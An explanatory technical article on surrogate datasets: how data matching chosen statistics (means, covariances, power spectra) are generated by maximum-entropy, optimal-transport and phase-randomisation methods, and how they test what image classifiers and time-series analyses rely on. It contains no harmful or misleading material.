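# Synthetic data matched to chosen statistics as a test of what a model relies on

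## What is a surrogate dataset, and what question does it answer?

A surrogate dataset is artificial data that match chosen statistics of a real dataset and are otherwise as random as possible. Machine-learning researchers use such data to find out which features of its input a trained model relies on. They give the model inputs that preserve only the chosen statistics and compare its outputs with those for real inputs. Physicists first developed the technique in the late 1980s and early 1990s to check claims that irregular measurements showed chaos, and neuroscientists later adopted it for recordings from many brain cells at once. Some machine-learning papers call a surrogate dataset a "clone".

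CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured the average value of every pixel in each class and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. They then generated new images that match the airplane photographs on these two statistics and are random in every other respect. These surrogate images look like blotchy noise, without wings or fuselage, but a network trained on the real photographs still has to give each one of the ten labels. If it answers "airplane" much more often than chance, the two statistics are enough to produce that label. If its answers are spread across the classes, its success on real airplanes probably depends on something the surrogates lack.

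The same set of statistics can capture more about some datasets than others. Applying the same procedure to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, produces legible digits.

### Pixels, coins and moments

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its developers adjust it on training data, which are examples with the right labels, and then measure it on held-back test data. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that get the right label. Loss is a finer score that training reduces. For most classifiers, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. With ten equally common classes, guessing reaches an accuracy of 10%, the chance level, and a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 2.3. A model that gives the right label a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9 on that input, so confident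 mistakes raise the loss sharply. A model that labels everything "airplane" also scores 10%, but it would score 100% on airplanes alone, so a test with surrogates needs all ten classes.

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its list has 3,072 numbers. The mean of the airplane class is a list of 3,072 averages, one for each position in the list. If airplane photographs tend to have sky in the upper corners, the averages for blue will be high there. The covariance of two of these numbers is positive if they tend to be above or below their averages together, as neighbouring pixels usually are, and zero if they have no linear relationship. A full table of covariances for one class has about 4.7 million distinct entries, so means and covariances can hold a lot of information even when a paper calls them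 "simple" statistics.

Both are cases of something more general. A moment is an average of a product of input coordinates, and its order is the number of factors, so the mean is first order. Raw moments have an awkward property. Two pixels that have nothing to do with each other, each averaging 0.5, still have an average product of 0.25. Subtract 0.5 × 0.5 and nothing remains, as it should. This subtraction turns the second moment into the covariance:

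$$\mathrm{cov}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j].$$

A cumulant is a moment of any order after the same kind of correction, which subtracts what the lower orders already account for. For example, a fair coin worth +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable, but the average fourth power is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal variable. The fourth-order cumulant subtracts three times the squared variance, which leaves −2 for the coin and 0 for the normal variable. Every cumulant above second order is zero for a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so its mean and covariance determine it completely. "Higher-order statistics" are the properties of a distribution that its mean and covariance do not determine.

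Coin tosses also show how a classifier can depend on such statistics. Suppose an "image" has three pixels, each +1 or −1. In both classes, coin tosses set the first two pixels. The third is their product in class one and minus their product in class two. Every pixel averages zero and every pair is uncorrelated in both classes, so the two classes have identical means and covariances. But the product of all three pixels is always +1 in class one and −1 in class two, so a classifier that computes it is right every time. Its accuracy drops to 50% on surrogates that keep only the means and covariances, because the three pixels are then independent tosses in both classes.

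We can now add a fourth pixel that is +1 in 99% of class one and −1 in 99% of class two, and a second classifier that uses only this pixel. The two classifiers score 100% and 99% on ordinary test data, so few people would ask how they differ. On the surrogates, the first classifier's score drops to 50% while the second's stays at 99%.

This difference is called reliance. A model relies on a feature to the extent that its decisions on real data would change if the feature were altered. The second classifier relies on the fourth pixel and the first does not, even though the pixel predicts the label very well. The pixel may also be a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is meant to test, and that fails when conditions change. For example, if the fourth pixel is a speck on the lens of the camera that took most of the class-one pictures,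 it is a shortcut, and it will no longer predict the label in pictures from a new camera. Such a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets later is called distribution shift. We can't tell a speck from a legitimate clue by the numbers alone, so identifying a shortcut always requires some knowledge of the task.

The worry has some basis in real networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites Jo and Bengio's finding that convolutional networks, a common type of image model, depended so heavily on surface statistics that applying a Fourier filter to the training images badly degraded test performance.

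### Surrogate testing of time series

The method grew out of attempts to detect chaos, which is motion that looks erratic but follows deterministic rules. By the late 1980s, researchers had algorithms that estimated whether a chaotic system had produced a given time series, a sequence of measurements at successive moments. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) called these algorithms "notoriously unreliable". Correlation between successive values was enough to make them indicate chaos where there was none. The paper proposed that researchers show that a simpler explanation fails before they argue for chaos.

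The analyst starts with a null hypothesis, a simple explanation of the data, for example that the series is random noise in which each value depends linearly on earlier ones. They then generate an ensemble of surrogate series that share certain properties with the real one, such as its mean, variance and frequency spectrum, and are otherwise random in the way the null hypothesis specifies. For the real series and every surrogate, they compute a discriminating statistic, a number that captures some aspect of a series, such as the error of a forecasting method. If the value for the real series differs clearly from the values for the surrogates, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

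In the simplest case, the null hypothesis is that successive values are independent, and shuffling the series produces a surrogate. Shuffling keeps the same values but removes any pattern in their order. Theiler and colleagues credit Scheinkman and LeBaron with using this method on stock-market returns.

Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, recommend judging whether the real value stands out by its rank alone. Suppose the analyst expects a real pattern to make forecasting easier, and generates 19 surrogates. If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is one more draw from the same source, and each of the 20 series is equally likely to have the smallest forecasting error. So if the real series has the smallest error, the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, is 1/20, or 0.05. If one surrogate has a smaller error,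 the p-value is 2/20. When a deviation in either direction would count, the same level of significance takes 39 surrogates, because the real series could have either the smallest or the largest error of the 40. In general, a one-sided test at level $\alpha$ needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ surrogates, so a test with 19 can never yield a p-value below 0.05.

Theiler and colleagues themselves mostly reported a different measure, the distance between the real value and the surrogate average in units of the surrogates' standard deviation:

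$$S = \frac{|Q_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{surr}}|}{\sigma_{\text{surr}}}.$$

This needs fewer surrogates, but converting it to a p-value requires the statistic to be normally distributed. They concede that ranks are more robust. Schreiber and Schmitz go further and discourage counting "sigmas" at all, because many measures of nonlinearity are far from normally distributed.

One example from the 1992 paper shows what the comparison buys. Theiler and colleagues took a series from the Mackey–Glass equation, which is known to be chaotic, and deliberately sampled it far too densely. The estimated dimension, roughly the number of variables at work, settled at a low value, and a naive reader would have announced chaos. But the surrogates settled at a low value too. The apparent finding was a by-product of the correlation between neighbouring samples. (With sparser sampling and a better algorithm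 the real series separated from its surrogates by a wide margin, so the naive reader would have been right for a bad reason.)

A rejection is evidence only against the null hypothesis that was tested. Theiler and colleagues confidently rejected linear Gaussian noise as an explanation of the sunspot record. When they widened the hypothesis to allow for a distorted measurement of such noise, the dimension statistic was no longer significant and the forecasting statistic was barely significant. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, teach the same progression as a standard set of tests, starting with shuffled series, then surrogates that keep the spectrum, then surrogates that also allow for a distorted measurement.

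Failure to reject the null hypothesis supports an even weaker conclusion than rejection does. Schreiber and Schmitz tested a monthly climate index, the Southern Oscillation Index from 1866 to 1994, against 99 surrogates. The real series was not the easiest to forecast, so the test did not reject linearity. The process might be linear, or forecasting error might not detect the kind of nonlinearity present. They thought it most likely that the climate is nonlinear and that one monthly series captures too little of it for the nonlinearity to show.

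The method is now used in many fields, including neuroscience, climate science, epidemiology and artificial intelligence (Moore and Altmann, 2026, *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions*). Moore and Altmann define a surrogate as an artificial version of an observed dataset, generated under a hypothesised model.

### Brain recordings

The neuroscience case is the closest to the later work on networks because its data also have very many dimensions. An electrode array records the firing rates of perhaps a hundred neurons while a subject performs different movements. Researchers had reported that the joint activity of neurons in motor cortex follows rotating paths, and read this as a clue to how the cortex generates movement. But a dataset that large can contain many patterns, and firing rates change smoothly over time and are similar across neurons.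 These properties might be almost enough on their own to produce rotations.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) built a control that uses surrogate datasets. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes these surrogates as matching the real neural recordings in their means and in their correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions, with no further structure. If the population is coordinated beyond these first- and second-order features, a measure of that coordination should be stronger in the real recordings than in the surrogates. If it is not, the reported pattern may be a by-product of simpler, already known features. The speech study applied the control to recordings from people with paralysis, to test whether rotations in neural activity during spoken words were surprising given how smooth the activity was.

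The control has the same limits as the older tests. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* ran its rotation analysis on 1,000 surrogate datasets of this kind. Rotations were significant in the full set of neurons, but not when the number of neurons was reduced to match the few available signals from muscles and limb movements. The brain activity was the same, but the test had less data.

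### From the data to the model

All of these tests examine what is in the data. The analyst knows how the statistic works, since it is a formula, but not what process produced the measurements. With an image classifier, the unknown is the network. One look at the surrogates is enough to show, without a significance test, that photographs of airplanes contain more than pixel averages and correlations. The network's accuracy serves as the discriminating statistic, and the question is whether it changes when the images keep only the chosen statistics. Data can contain structure that a model does not use, just as the first of the two coin classifiers did not use the fourth pixel.

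The size of a gap in accuracy matters much more than its p-value. Surrogate images are easy to generate in large numbers, and with 10,000 of them the sampling error on an accuracy near 10% is about 0.3 percentage points, so almost any gap will be statistically significant.

Belrose and colleagues give two criteria for saying that a model "uses" only low-order statistics. First, editing real inputs of one class so that their low-order statistics match those of another, which is called grafting, should make the model treat them as members of the other class. Second, replacing the inputs with surrogates, which deletes the higher-order information, should not harm the model's performance. The second coin classifier meets both criteria. Its labels switch when the fourth pixel of class-one images is changed to be distributed as in class two, and scrambling the other three pixels has no effect.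 The first classifier meets neither criterion. Real networks are rarely so clear-cut. Those that Belrose and colleagues studied met both criteria to a considerable degree early in training and much less later on.

Their experiment reversed that of Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), who trained networks on surrogates of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real photographs in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. In the simplest version, each class was a Gaussian clone, a surrogate drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of that class. Refinetti and colleagues wanted to shift attention from the function that a network learns to the features of the training data that influence it. Training on surrogates shows how much a network can learn from the chosen statistics alone, whereas testing on them shows what a network trained on real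 data responds to, which is closer to reliance as defined above. A network may be able to learn a good deal from covariances and still rely on something else when trained on the real photographs.

Both kinds of comparison remain in use. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), a study of models that generate images, describes two clones each of CIFAR-10 and the face dataset CelebA. One clone in each pair has the right pixel averages and independent noise, and the other also has the right covariance. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) trains a network to separate two classes and then tests it twice, the second time with one class replaced by Gaussian samples of the same mean and covariance. The two test sets differ only in the higher-order cumulants of that class, so any gap between the scores must come from those cumulants.

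## How do you keep chosen statistics and randomise the rest?

Surrogate images should match the chosen statistics of a set of photographs while carrying over as little else as possible. Doing both is hard, although matching alone is easy because the photographs themselves match perfectly. Infinitely many distributions share any given mean and covariance, so the test needs a rule for choosing one.

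### The maximum-entropy principle

The usual rule comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who proposed it in 1957. Among all distributions that agree with what you know, choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33. A distribution with less than the maximum entropy consistent with the chosen statistics is more predictable than those statistics justify.

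Coughlan (2010), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions and Their Relationship to Maximum Likelihood*, writes this knowledge as a list of averages. The expected value of each chosen function $f_k(x)$ under $p$ must equal $c_k$, the function's average over the real data. To match pixel means, we use the pixel values as the functions. To match covariances as well, we add the products of all pairs of pixels.

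To find the maximum, we give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_k$ and add it to the entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \lambda_0\Big(\sum_x p(x) - 1\Big) + \sum_k \lambda_k\Big(\sum_x p(x) f_k(x) - c_k\Big).$$

The term with $\lambda_0$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, a tiny change in any single $p(x)$ leaves $\mathcal{L}$ the same, so its derivative is zero:

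$$-\log p(x) - 1 + \lambda_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x) = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)\Big).$$

The constant $Z$ absorbs $\lambda_0$, and the other multipliers take whatever values make the averages come out right.

No other distribution does better. Suppose $q$ satisfies the same constraints. The logarithm of $p$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $f_k$, so it has the same average under $q$ as under $p$. It follows that

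$$H(p) - H(q) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \ge 0,$$

with equality only when $q$ and $p$ are the same.

The other statistics are randomised because the formula's exponent has terms only for the features we constrain. For example, if we constrain only single pixels, the exponent is a sum with one term per pixel. The density is then a product of one-pixel densities, so the pixels are independent and we don't need a separate step to remove correlations.

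If we constrain the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the exponent contains the pixels and their pairwise products, so it is a quadratic function. When pixels can take any real value, the density has a finite total only if this quadratic falls off in every direction. Completing the square then gives the Gaussian:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big).$$

The values the data can take matter as much as the constraints. Savin and Tkačik (2017), in *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building precise neural controls*, review the case of neurons that either fire or stay silent. The same constraints on means and covariances then produce the Ising model, a distribution over patterns of zeros and ones known from the physics of magnets. It is much harder to fit than a Gaussian because it requires a sum over every possible pattern, whereas a Gaussian's multipliers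 follow directly from the inverse covariance. Twenty neurons have about a million possible patterns, and with more than roughly twenty neurons, researchers have to approximate.

A single pixel shows what a limited range does. Suppose its brightness lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.3. With the mean as the only constraint, the density is an exponential cut off at both ends:

$$p(x) = \frac{b\,e^{-bx}}{1-e^{-b}}, \qquad \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{e^{b}-1} = 0.3.$$

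The second equation has no closed-form solution, but solving it numerically gives $b \approx 2.67$. The density falls from 2.87 at black to 0.20 at white. For a mean of 0.7 the curve is the mirror image, and for a mean of exactly 0.5 it is flat. If we fix the variance too, the exponent gains a squared term, and the density may be a truncated bell curve or, for a large variance, a U shape with most pixels near black or white.

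For continuous data, "most random" also depends on the scale of measurement. If we know only that brightness lies between 0 and 1, the principle gives a flat distribution of brightness. If we measured the square of brightness instead, it would give a flat distribution of squares, which means more bright pixels. In practice, researchers use the pixel values the network receives.

### Generating new images

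Belrose and colleagues apply the principle to each class separately, so every surrogate image has a label. Gaussian sampling is the simplest method that includes covariances. The program computes the class mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, draws a list $z$ of independent standard normal numbers, and outputs $x = \mu + Lz$. Multiplying $z$ by $L$ gives the result covariance $\Sigma$.

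Gaussian samples can, however, fall outside the range of valid pixel values. A pixel with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.25 falls below 0 or above 1 in about 12% of draws. An image with 3,072 such values would contain about 360 invalid ones, and a network might respond to those instead of to the missing higher-order statistics. Clipping the values to the valid range changes the statistics we wanted to keep, and in this example it raises the mean from 0.3 to 0.314.

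Sampling each pixel independently avoids the problem by not trying to match the covariances between pixels. For each position in the new image, the program draws a value from those that the real images of the class have at that position. A new airplane image, for example, combines 3,072 values drawn separately from real airplane photographs. Every value is taken from a real image, so it is valid, and every pixel keeps its full distribution, including its variance. This is only slightly more than a first-order match. Of the 4,720,128 distinct entries in the covariance matrix, the method keeps the 3,072 variances and sets the rest to zero.

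Belrose and colleagues also describe a stricter variant that keeps only the means and draws each pixel from the truncated exponential above. If a pixel is only ever black or white in the original data, independent sampling gives black or white again, whereas the exponential gives mostly greys.

To keep the covariances and the pixel range together, one would need the multipliers for a quadratic exponent inside a box with 3,072 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues know of no formula for them. Their program therefore skips the density and optimises a finite set of images directly. It treats all the pixel values as adjustable, holds them between 0 and 1, and changes them step by step to bring the means and covariances of the set to their targets. At the same time it maximises an estimate of entropy devised by Kozachenko and Leonenko, which for $n$ images with $d$ values each has the form

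$$\hat{H} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \rho_i + \text{constant},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from image $i$ to its nearest neighbour in the set. Images that crowd together lower the estimate, so the optimiser spreads them out. Without this term, the real photographs would be a perfect solution. The result is an approximation, with no guarantee that the optimiser finds the true maximum.

Generating about 200,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels with matched second-order statistics took 65 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about two cents. Matching third-order statistics means matching the averages of products of three pixel values. At this image size, a full table of those averages has 12,288 × 12,288 × 12,288 entries and needs nearly eight terabytes, so the program compares one slice at a time. This took 36 hours and cost about $14.50 for the same dataset. Larger images soon become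 impractical even at second order, because doubling the width and height multiplies the memory needed for a covariance matrix by 16.

### Editing real images

Grafting, the other approach, starts from real photographs and changes only the chosen statistics. It aims to alter each image as little as possible, to preserve the rest of its content. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding such minimal changes.

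For single pixels the method is quantile normalisation. Suppose we want to give cat photographs the pixel statistics of airplanes. If a cat photograph has a value at some position that exceeds 80% of the cats' values there, the program replaces it with the value that exceeds 80% of the airplanes' values. With $F$ for the share of a class at or below a given value, the edit is

$$x \mapsto F_{\text{airplane}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{cat}}(x)\big).$$

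Each pixel now has exactly the airplane distribution, but the cat images keep their rank order at every position, so most of the relationships between pixels remain. Belrose and colleagues show an image of a Pekinese dog altered in this way to have the pixel distributions of goldfish images. The fur turns reddish and the grass slightly darker, but the dog is still easy to recognize.

A narrower edit shifts only the mean and keeps every value in range. Say a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three images, and we want an average of 0.7. Adding the same amount to each would push the largest above 1, so the program sets that value to 1 and raises the other two by 0.2 each, giving 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Belrose and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the smallest total squared change.

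To change covariances too, they use the optimal-transport formula for two Gaussians. For a source class with mean $\mu_P$ and covariance $\Sigma_P$ and a target class with $\mu_Q$ and $\Sigma_Q$, it is

$$T(x) = A(x-\mu_P) + \mu_Q, \qquad A = \Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}.$$

With a single pixel, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations. In general, the edited images have covariance $A\Sigma_P A$, and substituting the formula for $A$ gives $\Sigma_Q$. This works even if the photographs aren't Gaussian, because the covariance after a linear map depends only on the covariance before it.

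Many other linear maps produce the right covariance, but they move the images further. Suppose two pixels are uncorrelated in the source class and have a covariance of 0.6 in the target, with all variances equal to 1. The formula replaces each pixel's deviation from its mean with about 0.95 of itself plus 0.32 of the other's, and the average squared movement is 0.21. A simpler map that changes only the second pixel has an average squared movement of 0.40.

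Ten classes require 90 such maps, one for each ordered pair. The formula doesn't keep pixels between 0 and 1, so these edits can produce values outside that range, as Gaussian sampling can.

### Randomising phases

The methods so far need many images of a class. With a single recording or a single picture, the standard tool is the Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its peaks fall. Phase randomisation keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random ones and adds the waves up again:

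$$y_t = m + \sum_{k=1}^{(N-1)/2} a_k \cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k t}{N} + \theta_k\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the real series, $N$ is its length (odd, for simplicity), $a_k$ is the amplitude of the wave that completes $k$ cycles over that length, and $\theta_k$ is a random angle. The squared amplitudes form the power spectrum, which determines how strongly values a given distance apart vary together. The surrogate has the same amplitudes as the real series, so it keeps all these correlations. Sharp events such as spikes and edges occur only where many waves line up, so randomising the angles removes them.

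The same procedure works on images, using two-dimensional waves. In *Morphological complexity of NGC 628*, Chanu, Amrutha and colleagues (2026) apply it to images of a spiral galaxy. They compare the galaxy with 60 surrogates at each wavelength and degree of smoothing to see whether the power spectrum alone accounts for their measures of its structure.

A Gaussian clone matches the covariance matrix of a class, which has a separate entry for every pair of positions, so it can reproduce the blue upper corners of airplane photographs. A phase-randomised photograph keeps the power spectrum, which depends only on the distance and direction between pixels and has no information about where in the frame anything was.

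The transform also treats a series as if its end joined onto its beginning. Schreiber and Schmitz demonstrate the problem with a smooth simulated series of 1,500 points that ended far from where it began. The jump between the two ends accounted for only 0.45% of the total power, but phase randomisation spread it over the whole surrogate as small, rapid fluctuations. Someone running a forecasting test could easily mistake these for a difference in dynamics. When Schreiber and Schmitz cut the series to 1,350 points so that its ends matched, the fluctuations disappeared. Photographs have the same problem, because their left and right edges seldom match.

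To keep the correlations between channels in a multichannel recording, the program has to add the same random angles to every channel. This preserves the differences between the channels' phases, which separate angles would destroy. In *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*, Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani (2026) tested a model that predicts each electrode's signal from a weighted sum of the others. It did much worse on surrogates, and they infer that it depends on organisation in time and across channels. But their published procedure randomises each channel separately, which destroys the correlations between channels. A weighted sum of simultaneous signals needs those correlations, so losing them could by itself explain the drop. Surrogates with shared angles would distinguish between the two explanations.

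Phase randomisation also pushes the surrogate's values towards a bell curve. Intervals between heartbeats are always positive, for example, but their surrogates may include negative values. The amplitude-adjusted version first replaces the real values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, then randomises the phases, then puts the original values back by rank, so the surrogate contains exactly the same values as the real series. However, its spectrum is slightly too flat, because the replacement by rank is inexact and its errors act like added white noise. Schreiber and Schmitz found a clear discrepancy of this kind in 4,096 breathing measurements from a patient with sleep apnoea.

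Their remedy, which Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, introduced, is to correct the spectrum and the values in turn:

1. Store the amplitudes of the real series and a sorted list of its values, then shuffle the series.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the current series. Replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases, and transform back. The spectrum is now right and the values are slightly wrong.
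3. Replace the smallest value with the smallest on the stored list, the second smallest with the second, and so on. The values are now right and the spectrum is slightly wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The last correction is exact, and the other is approximate. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend correcting the values last when the data are coarsely rounded, and the spectrum last when linear correlations dominate. They run the loop until it settles. Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani stop after five rounds, so it's worth checking how far their spectra still were from the target.

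### Matching on average or exactly

A maximum-entropy model fixes the expected value of a statistic, so a finite sample matches it only approximately. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give 50 heads on average, but the number typically varies by about five. Shuffling a real sequence with 50 heads gives exactly 50 every time. Physicists call an ensemble canonical if it fixes the average and microcanonical if it fixes the exact value. Savin and Tkačik point out the same difference in neuroscience, where shuffling a recording usually preserves the total number of spikes but sampling from a maximum-entropy model does not.

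In statistics the corresponding terms are typical and constrained surrogates. Theiler and Prichard, in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, introduce them with a simple case. To make a typical surrogate of Gaussian data, estimate the mean and standard deviation and draw new numbers with those parameters. To make a constrained one, take the same draw and rescale it so that its own mean and standard deviation equal those of the real data exactly:

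$$x' = \mu_{\text{real}} + (x - \mu_{\text{draw}})\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}}{\sigma_{\text{draw}}}.$$

This step can decide whether a test works. Theiler and Prichard tested whether data were Gaussian, using the average fourth power as the discriminating statistic and aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. With typical surrogates, the test almost never rejected the Gaussian hypothesis, even for data from a flat distribution. The average fourth power depends heavily on the variance, which differed from one surrogate to the next, and the resulting scatter hid the difference between the distributions. With constrained surrogates, the false-alarm rate was 5% as intended, and the test detected the flat distribution about as often as a test whose statistic doesn't depend on the variance. However, the spread of constrained surrogates is artificially narrow, so it isn't a valid error bar.

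For most distributions, simple rescaling is not enough. In September 2026, Moore and Altmann published a general method for continuous distributions. They draw each surrogate at random from a set of possible datasets. The set includes the real dataset, all its members have the same likelihood (probability density under the hypothesised family of distributions), and starting from any other member would give the same set. If the hypothesis is true, the real dataset is like another random draw from the set, so comparing it with the surrogates by rank is exact for any statistic.

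For Gaussian data, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the values and the sum of their squares. The program repeatedly picks three values at random and replaces them with three new values that have the same two sums. For example, 1, 2 and 6 can become 5, 4 and 0, because both sets sum to 9 and their squares sum to 41. The possible replacements form a circle, from which the program picks a point at random. By Moore and Altmann's formula, about 10,000 such moves are enough to randomise 1,000 values to within a relative error of about 0.1%. For an exponential distribution, the program keeps the sum fixed, and for a power law it keeps the product fixed.

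In their simulations, tests based on the largest value had the intended false-alarm rate with constrained surrogates. With typical surrogates the rate was usually too low, especially in small samples. But typical surrogates were sometimes better at detecting false hypotheses when the test looked for unusually large values. A constraint can also fix the quantity that a test measures. For uniform data, a constrained surrogate keeps the largest value, so a test based on that value has no power.

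Being free to choose the statistic can reveal a poor fit that a standard test misses. For the sizes of Australian bushfires in 2019–20, a standard test of fit rejected a lognormal distribution not much more often than expected by chance. When Moore and Altmann used constrained surrogates and tested the size of the largest fire, the rejection rate approached 100% as the sample approached the full dataset. The distribution fits most fires well but predicts too many enormous ones.

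Schreiber's *Constrained randomization of time series data* describes a more general method for sequences. The analyst expresses any constraints as a measure of mismatch, and a program searches through reorderings of the series for one with the lowest mismatch. The program uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse ordering early on to avoid getting stuck. This method avoids the false join between the two ends of the series but takes much more computing time.

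With image classifiers, an exact match matters less across the whole dataset. Over 5,000 Gaussian images, the variance of a pixel typically differs from its target by about 2%, which has little effect on an average over thousands of images. But a constraint can also apply to each image separately, and then generating more images does not remove the mismatch. Suppose half the photographs in a class are evenly dark, with a brightness of 0.2, and half are evenly bright, with a brightness of 0.8. A Gaussian clone matches the class average of 0.5, but many of its images are a medium grey that never occurs in the class. Phase randomisation keeps each photograph's average, so its surrogates are all dark or bright. It therefore preserves a higher-order property of the class that the clone discards, although it discards positions that the clone keeps.

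### Estimating a covariance with millions of entries

The Gaussian methods must estimate the 4,720,128 distinct entries of a covariance matrix from CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class. Each entry is fairly accurate on its own, but the errors combine to make the matrix as a whole much less accurate.

The effect shows up in the eigenvalues, which are the variances of the data along the matrix's eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions. If the pixels were independent with variance 1, every true eigenvalue would be 1. With 3,072 dimensions and 5,000 images, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.05 to 3.2, so the data would seem to vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others, purely by chance. With fewer images than dimensions, some estimated eigenvalues would be exactly zero and the matrix would have no inverse.

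The small eigenvalues do fairly little harm in Gaussian sampling, where they only make the samples vary too little in a few directions. They do more harm in the optimal-transport formula because it contains $\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$. An eigenvalue of 0.05 instead of 1 makes that factor more than four times too large, so the edit can amplify noise in the photograph.

Belrose and colleagues therefore use shrinkage. Linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix, such as one with equal variances and no correlations. In the example above, equal weights would narrow the range of eigenvalues to between 0.5 and 2.1. Shrinkage also weakens the strong correlations found in real photographs. If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, a 10% weight on the simple matrix reduces the covariance to 0.81 and makes the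 surrogates slightly grainier than the real class.

More data helps only if the images stay small. Belrose and colleagues collected 20,000 images per class for their 64 × 64 dataset, four times as many as in CIFAR-10. But each image also has four times as many values, so the ratio of images to dimensions is the same.

Whether to shrink at all depends on the purpose. Theiler and Prichard call the Fourier method an "atrociously overfit" model, since it fits about half as many parameters as there are data points. This overfitting is useful for their tests because the surrogates need to share the chance features of the real sample. A Gaussian clone usually represents the class in general, including images outside the sample, so reproducing the chance features of a sample of 5,000 images introduces errors.

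### Checking the result

The first check is whether the surrogates match the chosen statistics. You can split the real photographs of a class into two halves and measure how far their means and covariances differ. The surrogates should differ by about the same amount from photographs that weren't used to make them. The comparison should use the pixel values that reach the network, after any rescaling. Mirror images or random crops used in training also change the statistics.

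Checking that the other statistics have been randomised is harder, because there are too many higher-order statistics to measure them all. The best ones to check are those that are large in the real data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, are usually almost equal, with occasional big jumps at edges. If we simplify this so that the difference is 0 in 90% of cases and +1 or −1 equally often in the rest, its average fourth power is ten times its squared variance. In a Gaussian clone the ratio must be 3, whatever the covariance, so a value well above 3 means that some of the edges remain or that the program has a bug.

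For time series, Schreiber and Schmitz suggest measuring the average cube of the change from one moment to a later one. If a series repeatedly climbs by 1 four times and then drops by 4, its changes average zero, but their cubes average −12. Reversing the series gives +12. A linear Gaussian process looks the same in both directions, so its surrogates should scatter around zero. Many nonlinear processes are also nearly symmetric in time, so this check can miss them.

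The right target for a higher-order cumulant is its value under the maximum-entropy distribution for the constraints in use. Zero is the right target only for Gaussian surrogates. For example, the truncated exponential is skewed, and an independently sampled pixel that is equally likely to be black or white has a nonzero fourth-order cumulant. These properties come from the range of the data or from the distributions that the method deliberately preserves.

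A final check tests the whole procedure, including the network. You can generate a Gaussian dataset with the means and covariances of the real classes and treat it as the real data. You then estimate its covariances from the same number of images as before, make surrogates from those estimates, and run the network on both sets. The Gaussian data has no higher-order statistics to lose, so the two accuracies should agree. If they differ by, say, four percentage points, the likely cause is error in the estimated covariances, and a four-point gap on real photographs would mean very little.

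## What does a model's score on surrogate data prove?

Suppose a network labels 90% of real photographs correctly but only 30% of their Gaussian clones, and the clones have passed every check. The network may well rely on higher-order statistics, but the two scores aren't enough to prove it. What they prove depends on which model the experimenters trained, what data they trained it on, and what else changed when they removed those statistics.

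### Three designs

Researchers combine real and surrogate data in three main ways, two of which have already come up. Belrose and colleagues train a network on real data and test it on surrogates, and Refinetti and colleagues do the reverse.

Refinetti and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on Gaussian clones of CIFAR-10. For about the first 50 training steps, it was as accurate on real photographs as a ResNet18 trained on them. With images from two kinds of generative model, which also reproduce some higher-order structure, the match lasted about 1,000 steps for one kind and 2,000 for the other. They infer that the network trained on real photographs also learns means and covariances first and higher-order statistics later. The matching accuracies fit this inference but don't prove it, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

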